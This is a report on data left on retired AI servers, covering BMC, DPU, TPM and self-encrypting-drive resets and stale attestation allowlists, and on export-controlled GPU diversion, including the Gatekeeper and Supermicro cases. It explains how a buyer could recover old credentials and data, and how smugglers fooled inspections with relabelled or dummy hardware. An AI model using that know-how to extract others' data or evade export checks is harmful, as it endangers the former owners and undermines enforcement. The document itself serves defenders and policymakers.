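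IBM's process had removed the extra account but left the altered firmware, the BMC's logs and its root password in place. A malicious customer could therefore have left working code on the server when it passed to the next customer, and that customer could read a record of what the previous one had done. Eclypsium named the problem Cloudborne.

Eclypsium told IBM about the flaw in September 2018 and published its findings in February 2019. IBM rated the severity as low, while Eclypsium scored it 9.3 out of 10. According to The Register (2019), IBM said that it now erased the logs and regenerated the passwords, and that it had found no sign of anyone exploiting the flaw.

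The researchers tested one type of machine in one data center seven years ago, and they chose hardware they already knew to be vulnerable. Still, the result is useful for anyone checking a retired server. IBM's process cleared the BMC's list of accounts, which an administrator would look at first, so an inspector who checked only that list would have passed the machine.

### Resetting the controllers

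Reinstalling the operating system or replacing every drive does not erase the flash memory of the baseboard management controller (BMC). The operator has to reset the BMC separately or use a tool that covers the whole server.

HPE's *Secure Erase* wipes the attached drives and persistent memory, removes the BMC's accounts and logs, resets the startup settings, and deletes passwords and encryption keys from the TPM. It can take up to a day, and it produces a report for each drive. The person who runs it needs an account with every permission, a paid license and access to a switch on the main board, so a disposal firm without the operator's logins may be unable to start it.

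Dell lets an administrator erase components one by one. Its newest generation of servers lacks the menu option for retiring a machine, according to Dell's *PowerEdge* support page, so the administrator types a command that names each component to erase. Any component left out of the command keeps its data. Cisco gives separate procedures for resetting the startup settings and the baseboard management controller (BMC).

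For AI servers, the erasure instructions an operator is likely to find first may cover only the drives. Nvidia's *Security* page for the DGX H100 gives a secure deletion procedure for the solid-state drives, one at a time. A technician who follows it still has to reset the baseboard management controller and the Trusted Platform Module.

Newer servers such as Nvidia's GB200 have a second management controller, the HMC, besides the BMC. According to Nvidia's *Operational Security Requirements*, operators must reset the storage of the BMC, the HMC and the processors if technicians have used a debug token, which unlocks diagnostic functions. Resetting the HMC takes two commands, one for its settings and another to erase its flash. These instructions are for servers that stay in use, but an operator could follow the same steps before a sale.

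A disposal firm that receives a server without its passwords can often still get into the BMC. The operating system on the main processors can send commands to the BMC over an internal channel, and on several makes this channel gives full administrator rights without a login. Moore advises operators to switch the channel off, because an intruder on the server could use it too. Operators that do so should reset their BMCs before the machines leave, because resetting them afterward may be difficult.

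### DPUs and firmware settings

Operators who rent out machines often run their own network and storage software on a DPU to keep it away from the customer. The DPU then holds the operator's credentials, while the customer's data is on the server's drives. A script that erases every drive visible to the main operating system will normally miss the DPU's storage, because the DPU's own processor controls it.

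Nvidia's BlueField DPUs also have their own BMC. Nvidia's *Factory Reset* lists four steps: resetting this BMC, wiping the built-in flash and any NVMe drive, resetting the startup firmware, and resetting the network card's settings. Each step needs its own command, and most need the DPU's BMC password. Core 4's nodes had plain ConnectX-6 cards, so only the fourth step would apply to them.

Nvidia's *Factory Reset BMC* also describes a "secure factory reset" for a BMC that an attacker has compromised or that no longer responds. It performs the ordinary reset and then clears the configuration partition, which suggests that the ordinary reset can leave data there. The secure reset works only on the BlueField-3, and Nvidia labels it a beta feature in its 26.04 release. The page still has a placeholder instead of a description of a required command.

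In research from 2026, Moore traced, on seven platforms including the BlueField-3, how an attacker could progress from a network connection toward control of the server. This matters most to operators whose DPUs are running, while the simpler worry with a second-hand DPU is that nobody reset it.

The server's startup settings are a smaller risk. They can include an administrator's password, the addresses of the machines it boots from, and the login for network storage if the server starts from there. Network switches have similar leftovers. Nvidia's *Erase all Data from the Switch* recommends erasing a switch before returning it or moving it to another building, but the function exists on only three models and needs a working drive. (Researchers have also found companies' settings on resold routers and firewalls.)

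### A drive that unlocks itself

Operators can lock the data drives of a DGX A100 with Nvidia's software, but its design makes the lock almost useless when the whole server is sold. The same tool runs on the DGX H100, H200 and B200, according to Nvidia's *Installing the Software*.

Nvidia's *Managing the DGX A100 Self-Encrypting Drives* describes a command that gives each data drive a password and stores the passwords in a protected vault. If the administrator has enabled the TPM, the vault goes there. Otherwise it goes into a file on the server. A second command turns on locking. Each drive then locks when it loses power, and the server unlocks all of them automatically at the next start.

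If the operator sells this server complete, without erasing it, the data drives lock when the technician unplugs it and stay locked until the buyer switches it on. The boot drives then start the old operating system, the software fetches the drive passwords and the data drives unlock. The buyer still faces a login prompt. But Nvidia's tool does not cover the boot drives, so unless the operator encrypted them some other way, the buyer can start the machine from a USB stick and change the old system's login passwords.

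A TPM can withhold its keys if the startup software has changed. This does not help when the buyer starts the same software on the same machine, because the TPM cannot detect a change of owner.

| What the buyer receives | Can the buyer read the locked drives? |
|---|---|
| Data drives alone | No |
| Data drives, boot drives and TPM | Yes, after the first start |
| Data drives and TPM, with new boot drives | Possibly, because the TPM still holds the passwords |
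| The whole server, after someone cleared a TPM that held the vault | No, unless a copy of the passwords exists |

Nvidia recommends the TPM because the vault survives when the operator reinstalls the system, which explains the third row. This is convenient in daily use, but when the machine is retired, a technician who reinstalls the operating system may wrongly believe that it is clean.

The lock does protect drives that leave without the server, such as failed DGX drives returned to the manufacturer, because their passwords stay in the data center. Nokia's *Disk encryption* describes the same principle for its routers, whose disks nobody can decrypt with a different control card.

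Before selling the server, the operator should erase the drives and clear the TPM. Nvidia's tool has both an "erase" and a "disable" command, which a technician could confuse. "Disable" switches off locking but leaves the data in place, so a buyer could read it. The operator should also check for copies of the drive passwords, because Nvidia recommends backing them up and its export command writes every drive's serial number and password to a temporary file on the server.

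Some operators avoid the problem by having each node fetch its unlocking key from a server on their own network at every start, so it cannot unlock its drives in a buyer's building. Requiring a person to type a password would also work, but few operators would accept that for 1,200 nodes that restart without anyone nearby.

### Boot drives and management nodes

Ordinary compute nodes can hold secrets that work across a whole cluster. Slurm, a scheduler common on research clusters, usually uses a program called MUNGE to check who is submitting a job. Every node stores the same MUNGE key on its boot drive. Anyone who has the key and can reach the cluster's network can pose as any user.

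Boot drives may also contain the node's login keys, tokens for downloading private models, and passwords for shared storage. People leave credentials in scripts and command histories too, which no standard cleanup covers.

Management nodes hold more credentials. The node that installs software on the others needs their BMC passwords to restart them. A login node may have private keys that researchers copied there to reach other systems. In a Kubernetes cluster, the control nodes hold the private key of the cluster's certificate authority, and anyone who has it can issue a new administrator certificate. Kubernetes cannot revoke individual certificates, so after a leak the operator has to replace the certificate authority.

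If the operator retires the entire cluster at once, most of these secrets become useless, such as a MUNGE key for a scheduler that no longer exists. The ones that remain dangerous give access to systems outside the cluster, such as shared storage that the operator kept, the staff directory, cloud accounts or code repositories. Selling part of a cluster is riskier. If an operator sells 100 nodes and keeps 1,100 running with the same MUNGE key, each of the 100 boot drives holds a key that still works.

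Core 4's cluster had three management nodes in every rack. That is far more than a scheduler needs, so many of them probably did routine work, and a few may have held nearly all the important secrets.

Replacing a shared secret is more reliable than trying to erase every copy of it. Suppose all 2,100 nodes in that cluster had the same BMC password, and whoever prepared them missed one reset in a thousand. The chance that at least one node still had the password when it left would be 1 − 0.999^2,100, or about 88%. If the operator still uses the password elsewhere, changing it there makes every missed copy useless.

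Moore recommends a different username and password for every device. A buyer who recovers one of these passwords can log in only to the machine they already own. The operator then has to keep a list of thousands of passwords, which needs more protection than any single BMC.

Boot drives returned under warranty still contain credentials. If an operator replaces keys only when it decommissions a server, anyone who obtains one of those drives could use the credentials until then.

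### Identity keys in accelerators

Each H100, the first GPU with confidential computing in Wang and Oswald's comparison, contains a private key that no owner can erase. Nvidia fuses the key into the chip so that the chip can prove its identity.

In *attestation*, a GPU proves what it is to a remote computer, the verifier. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes the steps. The verifier collects five certificates that link the GPU's fused key to Nvidia's root certificate, and checks each link. The GPU combines its fused secret with measurements of its firmware to produce a signing key, then signs a report with it that identifies its firmware and driver. The verifier compares the report with approved versions.

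Nvidia says that attestation confirms that systems are "authentic, unmodified, and operating as intended", but this does not show who owns them. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) adds that attestation does not establish where a machine physically is. An H100 in a buyer's warehouse can therefore pass the same test it passed in the seller's data center.

A sold GPU may still have access to a company's secrets if the company uses attestation to decide which machines can receive them. Suppose the company stores its model weights encrypted, and a server gives the decryption key only to approved machines. If the server accepts any authentic GPU with approved software, a sold GPU has no more access than a new one. If the server accepts only devices on a list, a sold GPU stays approved until someone removes it from the list.

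A buyer would still have to reach the key server from their own network, which a careful company would prevent. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) also describes a verifier that checks both the GPU and a signed measurement of the virtual machine's software, so the buyer would have to run the seller's approved software and could not substitute a program that copies the weights.

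Physical possession weakens that protection. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defending AI labs against the most capable states, notes that commercial threat models for such chips exclude physical attacks, which a buyer of the hardware could attempt. The scenario is an inference from how attestation works, but deleting an entry from a list takes almost no effort.

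The seller has to do this itself. Nvidia runs the certificate system for its devices, and according to its *GPU Claims*, a verifier's results can include a certificate's status and the reason for any revocation. If Nvidia revoked a GPU's certificate because of a sale, other verifiers would reject the GPU too, and the new owner would lose a function they had paid for. Revocation is appropriate when a key has been compromised, and an ordinary sale does not compromise the key.

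The entries to remove include devices other than GPUs. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes a separate certificate chain for the BlueField-3, and Nvidia's switch trays arrive with an attestation key in their TPM, according to Nvidia's *TPM Certificates*. Reading a GPU's identity requires a working server, so a seller should record which identity belongs to which serial number while the machines are still running. The same applies to an accelerator sent back for repair, since the manufacturer may return a different one.

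## Resale brokers and the diversion of export-controlled chips

US export rules continue to apply to an Nvidia H100 under every later owner, inside and outside the United States. Diversion means moving controlled goods to a buyer, place or use that the rules forbid, and US prosecutors have described several schemes that diverted Nvidia accelerators to China. If a diverted server still held its previous owner's files, the sale would cause both an export violation and a data leak. Nobody has reported such a case. Most of the smuggled hardware with a known origin seems to have been new, so it would not have held a previous owner's data.

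### Why a six-year-old A100 still needs a license

US export controls apply equally to new and used chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes the rules, judges a chip by its theoretical peak speed, which does not fall with age. BIS first restricted AI chips in October 2022. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) introduced the current measure, total processing performance (TPP).

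To calculate TPP, one takes the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second and multiplies it by the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia rates the A100 at 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

312 × 16 = 4,992

The strictest controls start at a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800, which the A100 exceeds by 4%. Its TPP is the same for 16-bit and 8-bit numbers, because it processes 8-bit numbers twice as fast but they are half as long. A further test covers smaller chips with high performance for their size, if they have a TPP of at least 1,600 and at least 5.92 TPP per square millimeter. The A100 also meets this test, with 6.04 TPP per square millimeter on its 826-square-millimeter main die.

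The H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of roughly 15,800, more than three times the limit. The A800, which Nvidia made for Chinese customers after the 2022 rule, has the same TPP as the A100 but slower links between chips. The 2023 rule dropped the 2022 rule's link speed criterion, so a broker who finds A800s in a used lot cannot treat them as exempt.

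The controls also cover computers that contain these chips, but not bare NVMe drives, which are the parts most likely to hold model weights. A disposal firm that takes a server apart may therefore need a license under these controls to export the accelerators but not the drives.

Model weights are no longer under export control. In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule put export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS never enforced the rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026, which ended the controls on weights.

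### What a seller has to find out about the buyer

A sale within the United States needs no license, so Core 4 Solutions could deliver its 9,600 A100s to an American address without one. But a seller who knows that the buyer plans an illegal export also breaks the law, and the export regulations define "knowledge" to include being aware that such an export is highly probable. BIS publishes a list of warning signs, such as a buyer whose business does not fit the product, a buyer who won't say what the product is for, and a freight company given as the final address.

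A seller exporting a chip has to check where it is going, who ultimately owns the buyer, and what the buyer will do with it. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) summarizes the older rules as requiring a license for exports to about 40 countries, and for exports to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever the chip is going.

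On 19 November 2026 BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the list of destinations. Recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt but must file monthly reports, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

The same rule also requires a license for sales to a data center anywhere in the world if the seller knows that the data center will give companies from China or the other restricted countries access to more than 12 million TPP. That is about 2,400 A100s, or about 750 H100s according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. Core 4's cluster totals 47.9 million TPP, so a foreign owner would cross the limit by renting a little over a quarter of it to a Chinese company.

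That duty continues after delivery. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that a data center that later starts renting restricted amounts of computing to such customers then needs authorization, even for chips it already has. The exporter must tell the data center this, and BIS expects the exporter to keep records of how the data center checks its own customers. According to Katten, if the data center withholds this information, the law presumes that the seller knew of a forbidden use.

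A cloud company or server maker with a compliance department and ongoing customer relationships can probably do this, but it is much harder for a broker that sells one lot of used servers to a stranger and never hears from the buyer again.

Some brokers advertise export-control checks. Maxicom, which operates in Malaysia, says it classifies each part, asks for a statement from the end user where the rules require one, and refuses a sale if the license position is unclear. It tells sellers that it pays less for parts that can legally go to fewer destinations. It also lists live prices for the United Arab Emirates, India, Singapore, Canada and Hong Kong, which US export law treats as part of China. A buyer in Hong Kong can have a license, so a price there is not evidence of illegal sales. Maxicom last updated the page in April 2026, before Malaysia and Singapore joined the list of destinations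 that need a license.

### Licensed sales to China

Some exports of advanced chips to China became legal in 2026. Until January, the Bureau of Industry and Security presumed that it would refuse a license for such exports. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this presumption with a decision on each application. The policy covers the H200 (the H100's successor, with more memory) and "less advanced chips", so the A100 appears to qualify.

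BIS wrote its conditions for chip sales to China with manufacturers in mind. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists four: a product's sales to China and Macau may not exceed half of the amount shipped to US customers, production for China must not take factory capacity from American buyers, the Chinese customer must screen its own users, and a third party in the United States must test the chips. A broker selling used A100s could easily show that the sale takes up no factory capacity, but it has no obvious way to calculate the 50% share for a chip that other companies sold years ago.

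Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H100- and H200-generation chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping them but gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. The Chinese government has also restricted imports. Financial Express cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong waiting for permission to enter the mainland. If legal supply stays this uncertain, Chinese buyers have more reason to consider smuggled or used chips.

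### Operation Gatekeeper

The Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, from December 2025, gives the clearest account of a smuggling route. Alan Hao Hsu of Texas and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to exporting or trying to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. Prosecutors also charged Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, but the claims against them are allegations.

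1. Money arrived from China. Hao Global received more than $50 million in wire transfers.
2. Companies in the United States bought the accelerators and claimed that they were for American customers or for countries that needed no license.
3. The sellers delivered to US warehouses, where Gong's workers allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of "SANDKYAN", a company that did not exist.
4. The shippers declared the goods as something else. Gong's group allegedly called them generic computer parts.
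5. The chips went to mainland China, Hong Kong and other places. Yuan allegedly arranged for inspectors to look over the relabeled goods for a Hong Kong logistics company and agreed to tell them not to mention China.

The Justice Department does not say whether the hardware was new or used, but court papers that The Wire China examined give some indication. On 15 January 2025 a company called Fortune Global wired Hao Global $1.5 million. Two days later Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit on a $55.6 million order for 300 baseboards with 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s, or eight accelerators per board.

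An order of that size from a major manufacturer was almost certainly for new boards. Even a used baseboard would have been useless to somebody looking for model weights, because it is only the part of the server that carries the accelerators and has no drives, ordinary processors or main memory. The Lenovo order accounts for at most about a third of the $160 million, and the origin of the rest is not public.

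### The Supermicro servers

In the largest case, prosecutors in March 2026 charged Wally Liaw, a senior vice president of the server manufacturer Supermicro, and two other men, Steven Chang and Willy Sun. According to AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026), Liaw and Chang allegedly directed executives of a company in Southeast Asia to order $2.5 billion of its servers in 2024 and 2025. Workers repackaged some of the machines, and at least $510 million of them went to China. Supermicro is not a defendant and says the alleged conduct broke its policies.

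In August 2025, Supermicro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers at the buyer. Prosecutors allege that the real machines had already gone to China and that the inspectors saw non-working dummies. TechRadar's *The biggest heist of the US-China Chip War* adds that the dummies had Supermicro's own labels and boxes.

A recording allegedly shows Sun and others using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers from one machine to another in December, the night before a Commerce Department inspection. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in November 2026. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang is still at large.

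These servers came from the factory, so they were new when the Southeast Asian company bought them. Reports do not mention their drives, but any fitted at the factory would have been blank.

### The A100s from Tampa and other cases

Only one of the known cases involves A100s, the chips that operators are now retiring in large numbers. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) reports that the buyer, a Tampa company called Janford Realtor, exported 400 A100s through Malaysia and Thailand, and that agents stopped a later shipment of 50 H200s. *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* (Maruccia) reports instead that the H200s got through. Janford also dealt in ten HP supercomputers built for Nvidia chips.

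The scheme began in 2023, when the A100 was three years old and Nvidia had already launched its successor. The A100s could plausibly have been used, or new ones that a dealer had left over. The $3.89 million that Janford received from China was not for the A100s alone, so it can't be used to tell whether they were new or used.

In October 2026 prosecutors brought a case against Earthmade Computer, a California reseller. Dennis describes shipments of servers from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur and on to China, which prosecutors estimate were worth $300 million. Prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, charged nine people in August over 130 servers containing Nvidia B300 chips, and 74 of the servers allegedly reached China. Nvidia launched the B300 in 2025, so few if any data centers would have retired one by then.

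| Case | Hardware | New or used? | Drives? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation Gatekeeper | H100s and H200s, partly on 300 Lenovo baseboards | New, to judge by the Lenovo order | None on a baseboard |
| Supermicro | Complete servers, some with the B200 | New, ordered from the manufacturer | Not reported |
| Tampa | 400 A100s, plus H200s and HP supercomputers | Not reported; the A100s could be used | Not reported |
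| Earthmade | Complete servers | Not reported | Not reported |
| Keelung, Taiwan | B300 servers | Almost certainly new | Not reported |

Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports on a CBS News investigation that may involve second-hand hardware. CBS found that some US companies with Chinese owners had bought advanced chips and then leased or sold them to companies in Southeast Asia. If the US companies used the machines first, any files left on the drives would be their own, so the leak would expose a Chinese-owned company's data to its customers rather than an American lab's model weights.

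### The allegations about Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore, is the best-known company in the debate about chip diversion, but nobody has publicly charged it with smuggling chips. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and has since passed it to the Justice Department. *Nvidia Executives Face Senate Scrutiny Over Megaspeed Chip Sales*, an article on the aggregator Head Topics, reports that Megaspeed had imported about $2 billion of Nvidia hardware into Southeast Asia by the second half of 2024. It also cites a Bloomberg report that Chinese companies linked to Megaspeed and one of its executives, Alice Huang, had installed smuggled Nvidia chips at a site in Shanghai, according to filings with Chinese regulators.

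Megaspeed denies all the smuggling claims. China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026) quotes a statement in which the company says that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia inspected its sites over six months and found no evidence of illicit transfers. Nvidia says the claims were "thoroughly investigated and debunked last year."

Nvidia's later conduct is somewhat at odds with that. IBTimes UK's *'You Want Us To Believe You're This Naive?'* reports that Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list in June 2025. On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that he did not believe Megaspeed had diverted chips. He has a personal interest in the matter, because he also testified to a past relationship with Alice Huang, who is not related to him. Global Times' *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility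 is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026) reports that he said in the same hearing that recent reports raised further questions and that he wanted "to get to the bottom of this". Site visits are also weaker evidence than they sound if the Supermicro allegations about dummy servers are true.

We would learn little about leftover data from the Megaspeed case even if investigators confirmed every allegation, because the company, an official Nvidia partner, appears to have bought new hardware. Any files on the drives would have come from its own customers, and the customer Nvidia named when it vetted Megaspeed was the Chinese company Alibaba.

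### Four conditions for a leak

A diverted server can expose an earlier owner's weights or data only if it is second-hand and still has its drives, or controllers with live credentials. Whoever prepared the server must also have failed to erase these components, and someone who receives it must be able and willing to look.

None of the five cases in the table clearly meets the first condition. Three appear to involve new hardware, at least in the part whose origin is known, and the condition of the hardware in the Tampa and Earthmade cases is unreported. These cases are weak evidence about smuggling as a whole, because prosecutors tend to find the biggest shipments. A $55.6 million order with Lenovo leaves records that buying a few used nodes from brokers does not. If used servers do go to China in small lots, court cases are unlikely to show it.

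The Tampa shipment shows how the other conditions would reduce the risk. A high estimate would assume that the 400 A100s left as 50 complete used servers with all their drives, although Dennis describes only chips. If the former owners had failed to erase one server in a thousand, the chance that at least one of the 50 still held data would be about 5%. At one in a hundred, it would be about 39%. For that data to matter, the server would also need to hold something better than a model anyone can download.

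Smugglers' methods also work against the second condition. Smugglers strip labels and repack goods to hide where they came from. Accelerators are the valuable part, and a dealer can ship them as modules or baseboards and sell the rest locally. The Gatekeeper boards never had drives.

### The buyers most likely to look

The strongest reason to worry about data left on diverted hardware is who buys it. A typical buyer of a used server wants cheap computing and will probably install a new operating system on the first day. The customers who pay smugglers' prices are often companies that build AI models, with engineers who would recognize a checkpoint, the hardware to run it, and a commercial reason to want it. US officials have claimed that the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI trained on banned Nvidia chips, and The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure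 mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models consistent with such hardware. A state intelligence service would have an even stronger motive to look for leftover data.

The former owner would also have less recourse than after an ordinary sale. It could not find the machine or ask for it back, and a court order would be of little use.

Buyers of diverted chips mostly want recent ones. The Supermicro case involved the B200, one of the best accelerators available when the orders were placed, and the chips in the patterns study are of the same generation. Six-year-old A100s are much less attractive to a company that trains frontier models, and less likely to hold anyone's newest weights. The H100 is currently the chip that is both old enough to retire and good enough to smuggle. The supply of such chips will grow as operators replace more H100s, so cases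 up to 2026 may understate the later risk.

A buyer who wants the data has a stronger reason to avoid smuggling. Somebody looking for weights could use a front company to buy a used server legally inside the United States, then copy the drives there. Operation Gatekeeper shows that front companies are easy to set up. Sending the contents of a DGX's eight data drives, about 30 TB, abroad over an ordinary one-gigabit connection would take under three days. Because the accelerators could stay in the United States, export controls on chips would not stop this, and customs would have no shipment to inspect.

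### Used and dismantled accelerators inside China

China has its own second-hand trade, partly because Nvidia refuses to repair or support restricted products there. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small companies, mostly in Shenzhen, specialized in repairing Nvidia's AI chips, chiefly A100s and H100s, and that one of them handled up to 500 a month. They fix circuit boards, replace faulty memory and test the repaired hardware. There is no reliable figure for how many used accelerators are sold.

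Workshops of this kind mostly receive accelerators without the rest of the server. A technician can test a loose module or baseboard in the workshop's own server, so the owner's drives can stay in the data center. When a customer sends a whole server, the repairer has access to everything in it.

The former owner of a server resold inside China is usually another company in China. If the drives still hold model weights, those weights most likely belong to a Chinese developer or come from one of the open models that Chinese companies publish for free. Chinese users still face a privacy risk, because disposal firms in China can miss a drive as easily as American ones. But this trade can pass on an American lab's data only if a used American server has entered it.

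### Serial numbers, custody records and location checks

Nvidia has long described its export controls as strict. According to Maruccia, a company spokesman told reporters after the Tampa charges that the controls extend to sales of older accelerators on secondary markets. A year later Huang acknowledged that smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips to China, and Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling* quotes him blaming "our customer's customer's customer". A used chip is already about that far removed from its manufacturer when it is first resold.

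The Chip Security Act would make BIS require a security mechanism for controlled chips sent abroad. The mechanism could be an on-site inspection, a statement from the company, or a signal showing the chip's approximate location. In early December 2026, the act cleared the last committee objection to its inclusion in the annual defense bill, though Congress had not yet passed that bill, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

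A server in a known place can work out the farthest a chip could be by timing its replies. The server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its built-in key, and the server measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 km away, because the signal had to go both ways. Shanghai is about 3,800 km from Singapore, so a chip in Shanghai could not pass as one in a Singapore data center. A smuggler could delay the replies, but that would only make the chip look farther away. They could also keep the chip off the network, but the missing replies would be a warning.

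The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirement "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia told him privately that it could meet it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has since announced tracking software called Fleet Intelligence. Tracking is harder on older chips such as the A100, which lacks the confidential computing mode that lets an H100 sign reports about itself.

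In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) argues that the House committee's March 2026 version has a weakness: BIS could choose site audits instead of signals, and the audits need only be "periodic". An operator who knows the date can move hardware before the auditors arrive. Rehman disclaims legal expertise, but the Supermicro indictment describes nearly the same tactic, with dummies in place of the missing machines.

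None of these proposals deals with leftover data. The bill applies to chips that leave the country, and a location signal from an accelerator gives no information about a drive.

| Measure | Against diversion | Against leftover data |
|---|---|---|
| Checking accelerators' serial numbers where they are installed | Useful, if inspectors read them from the chips and not from stickers | No effect |
| Matching drives' serial numbers to erasure certificates | No effect | Shows which drives nobody erased |
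| Custody record for the whole machine at every sale | Useful until one owner stops keeping it | Shows who had the drives, and little about what was on them |
| Location signals | Useful for recent chips on a network | No effect |
| Checks on the buyer | Catch careless front companies | May put off a few buyers with bad intentions |

A custody record comes closest to serving both data security and export enforcement if it lists the serial number of every part, not just the server's. The operator could make one while the machine is still running, using a script to read the serial numbers of the accelerators, drives and network cards electronically. This is quick and avoids relying on stickers, which can be moved with a hair dryer. The operator would use the drive numbers to confirm that it had erased every drive before the equipment was collected. BIS or a manufacturer could later use the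 accelerator numbers to find out which sale a smuggled chip had passed through.

The drive check depends only on the operator and its contractor, who finish it before the sale, but tracing a chip depends on every later owner continuing the record, including any who bought the machine to smuggle it.
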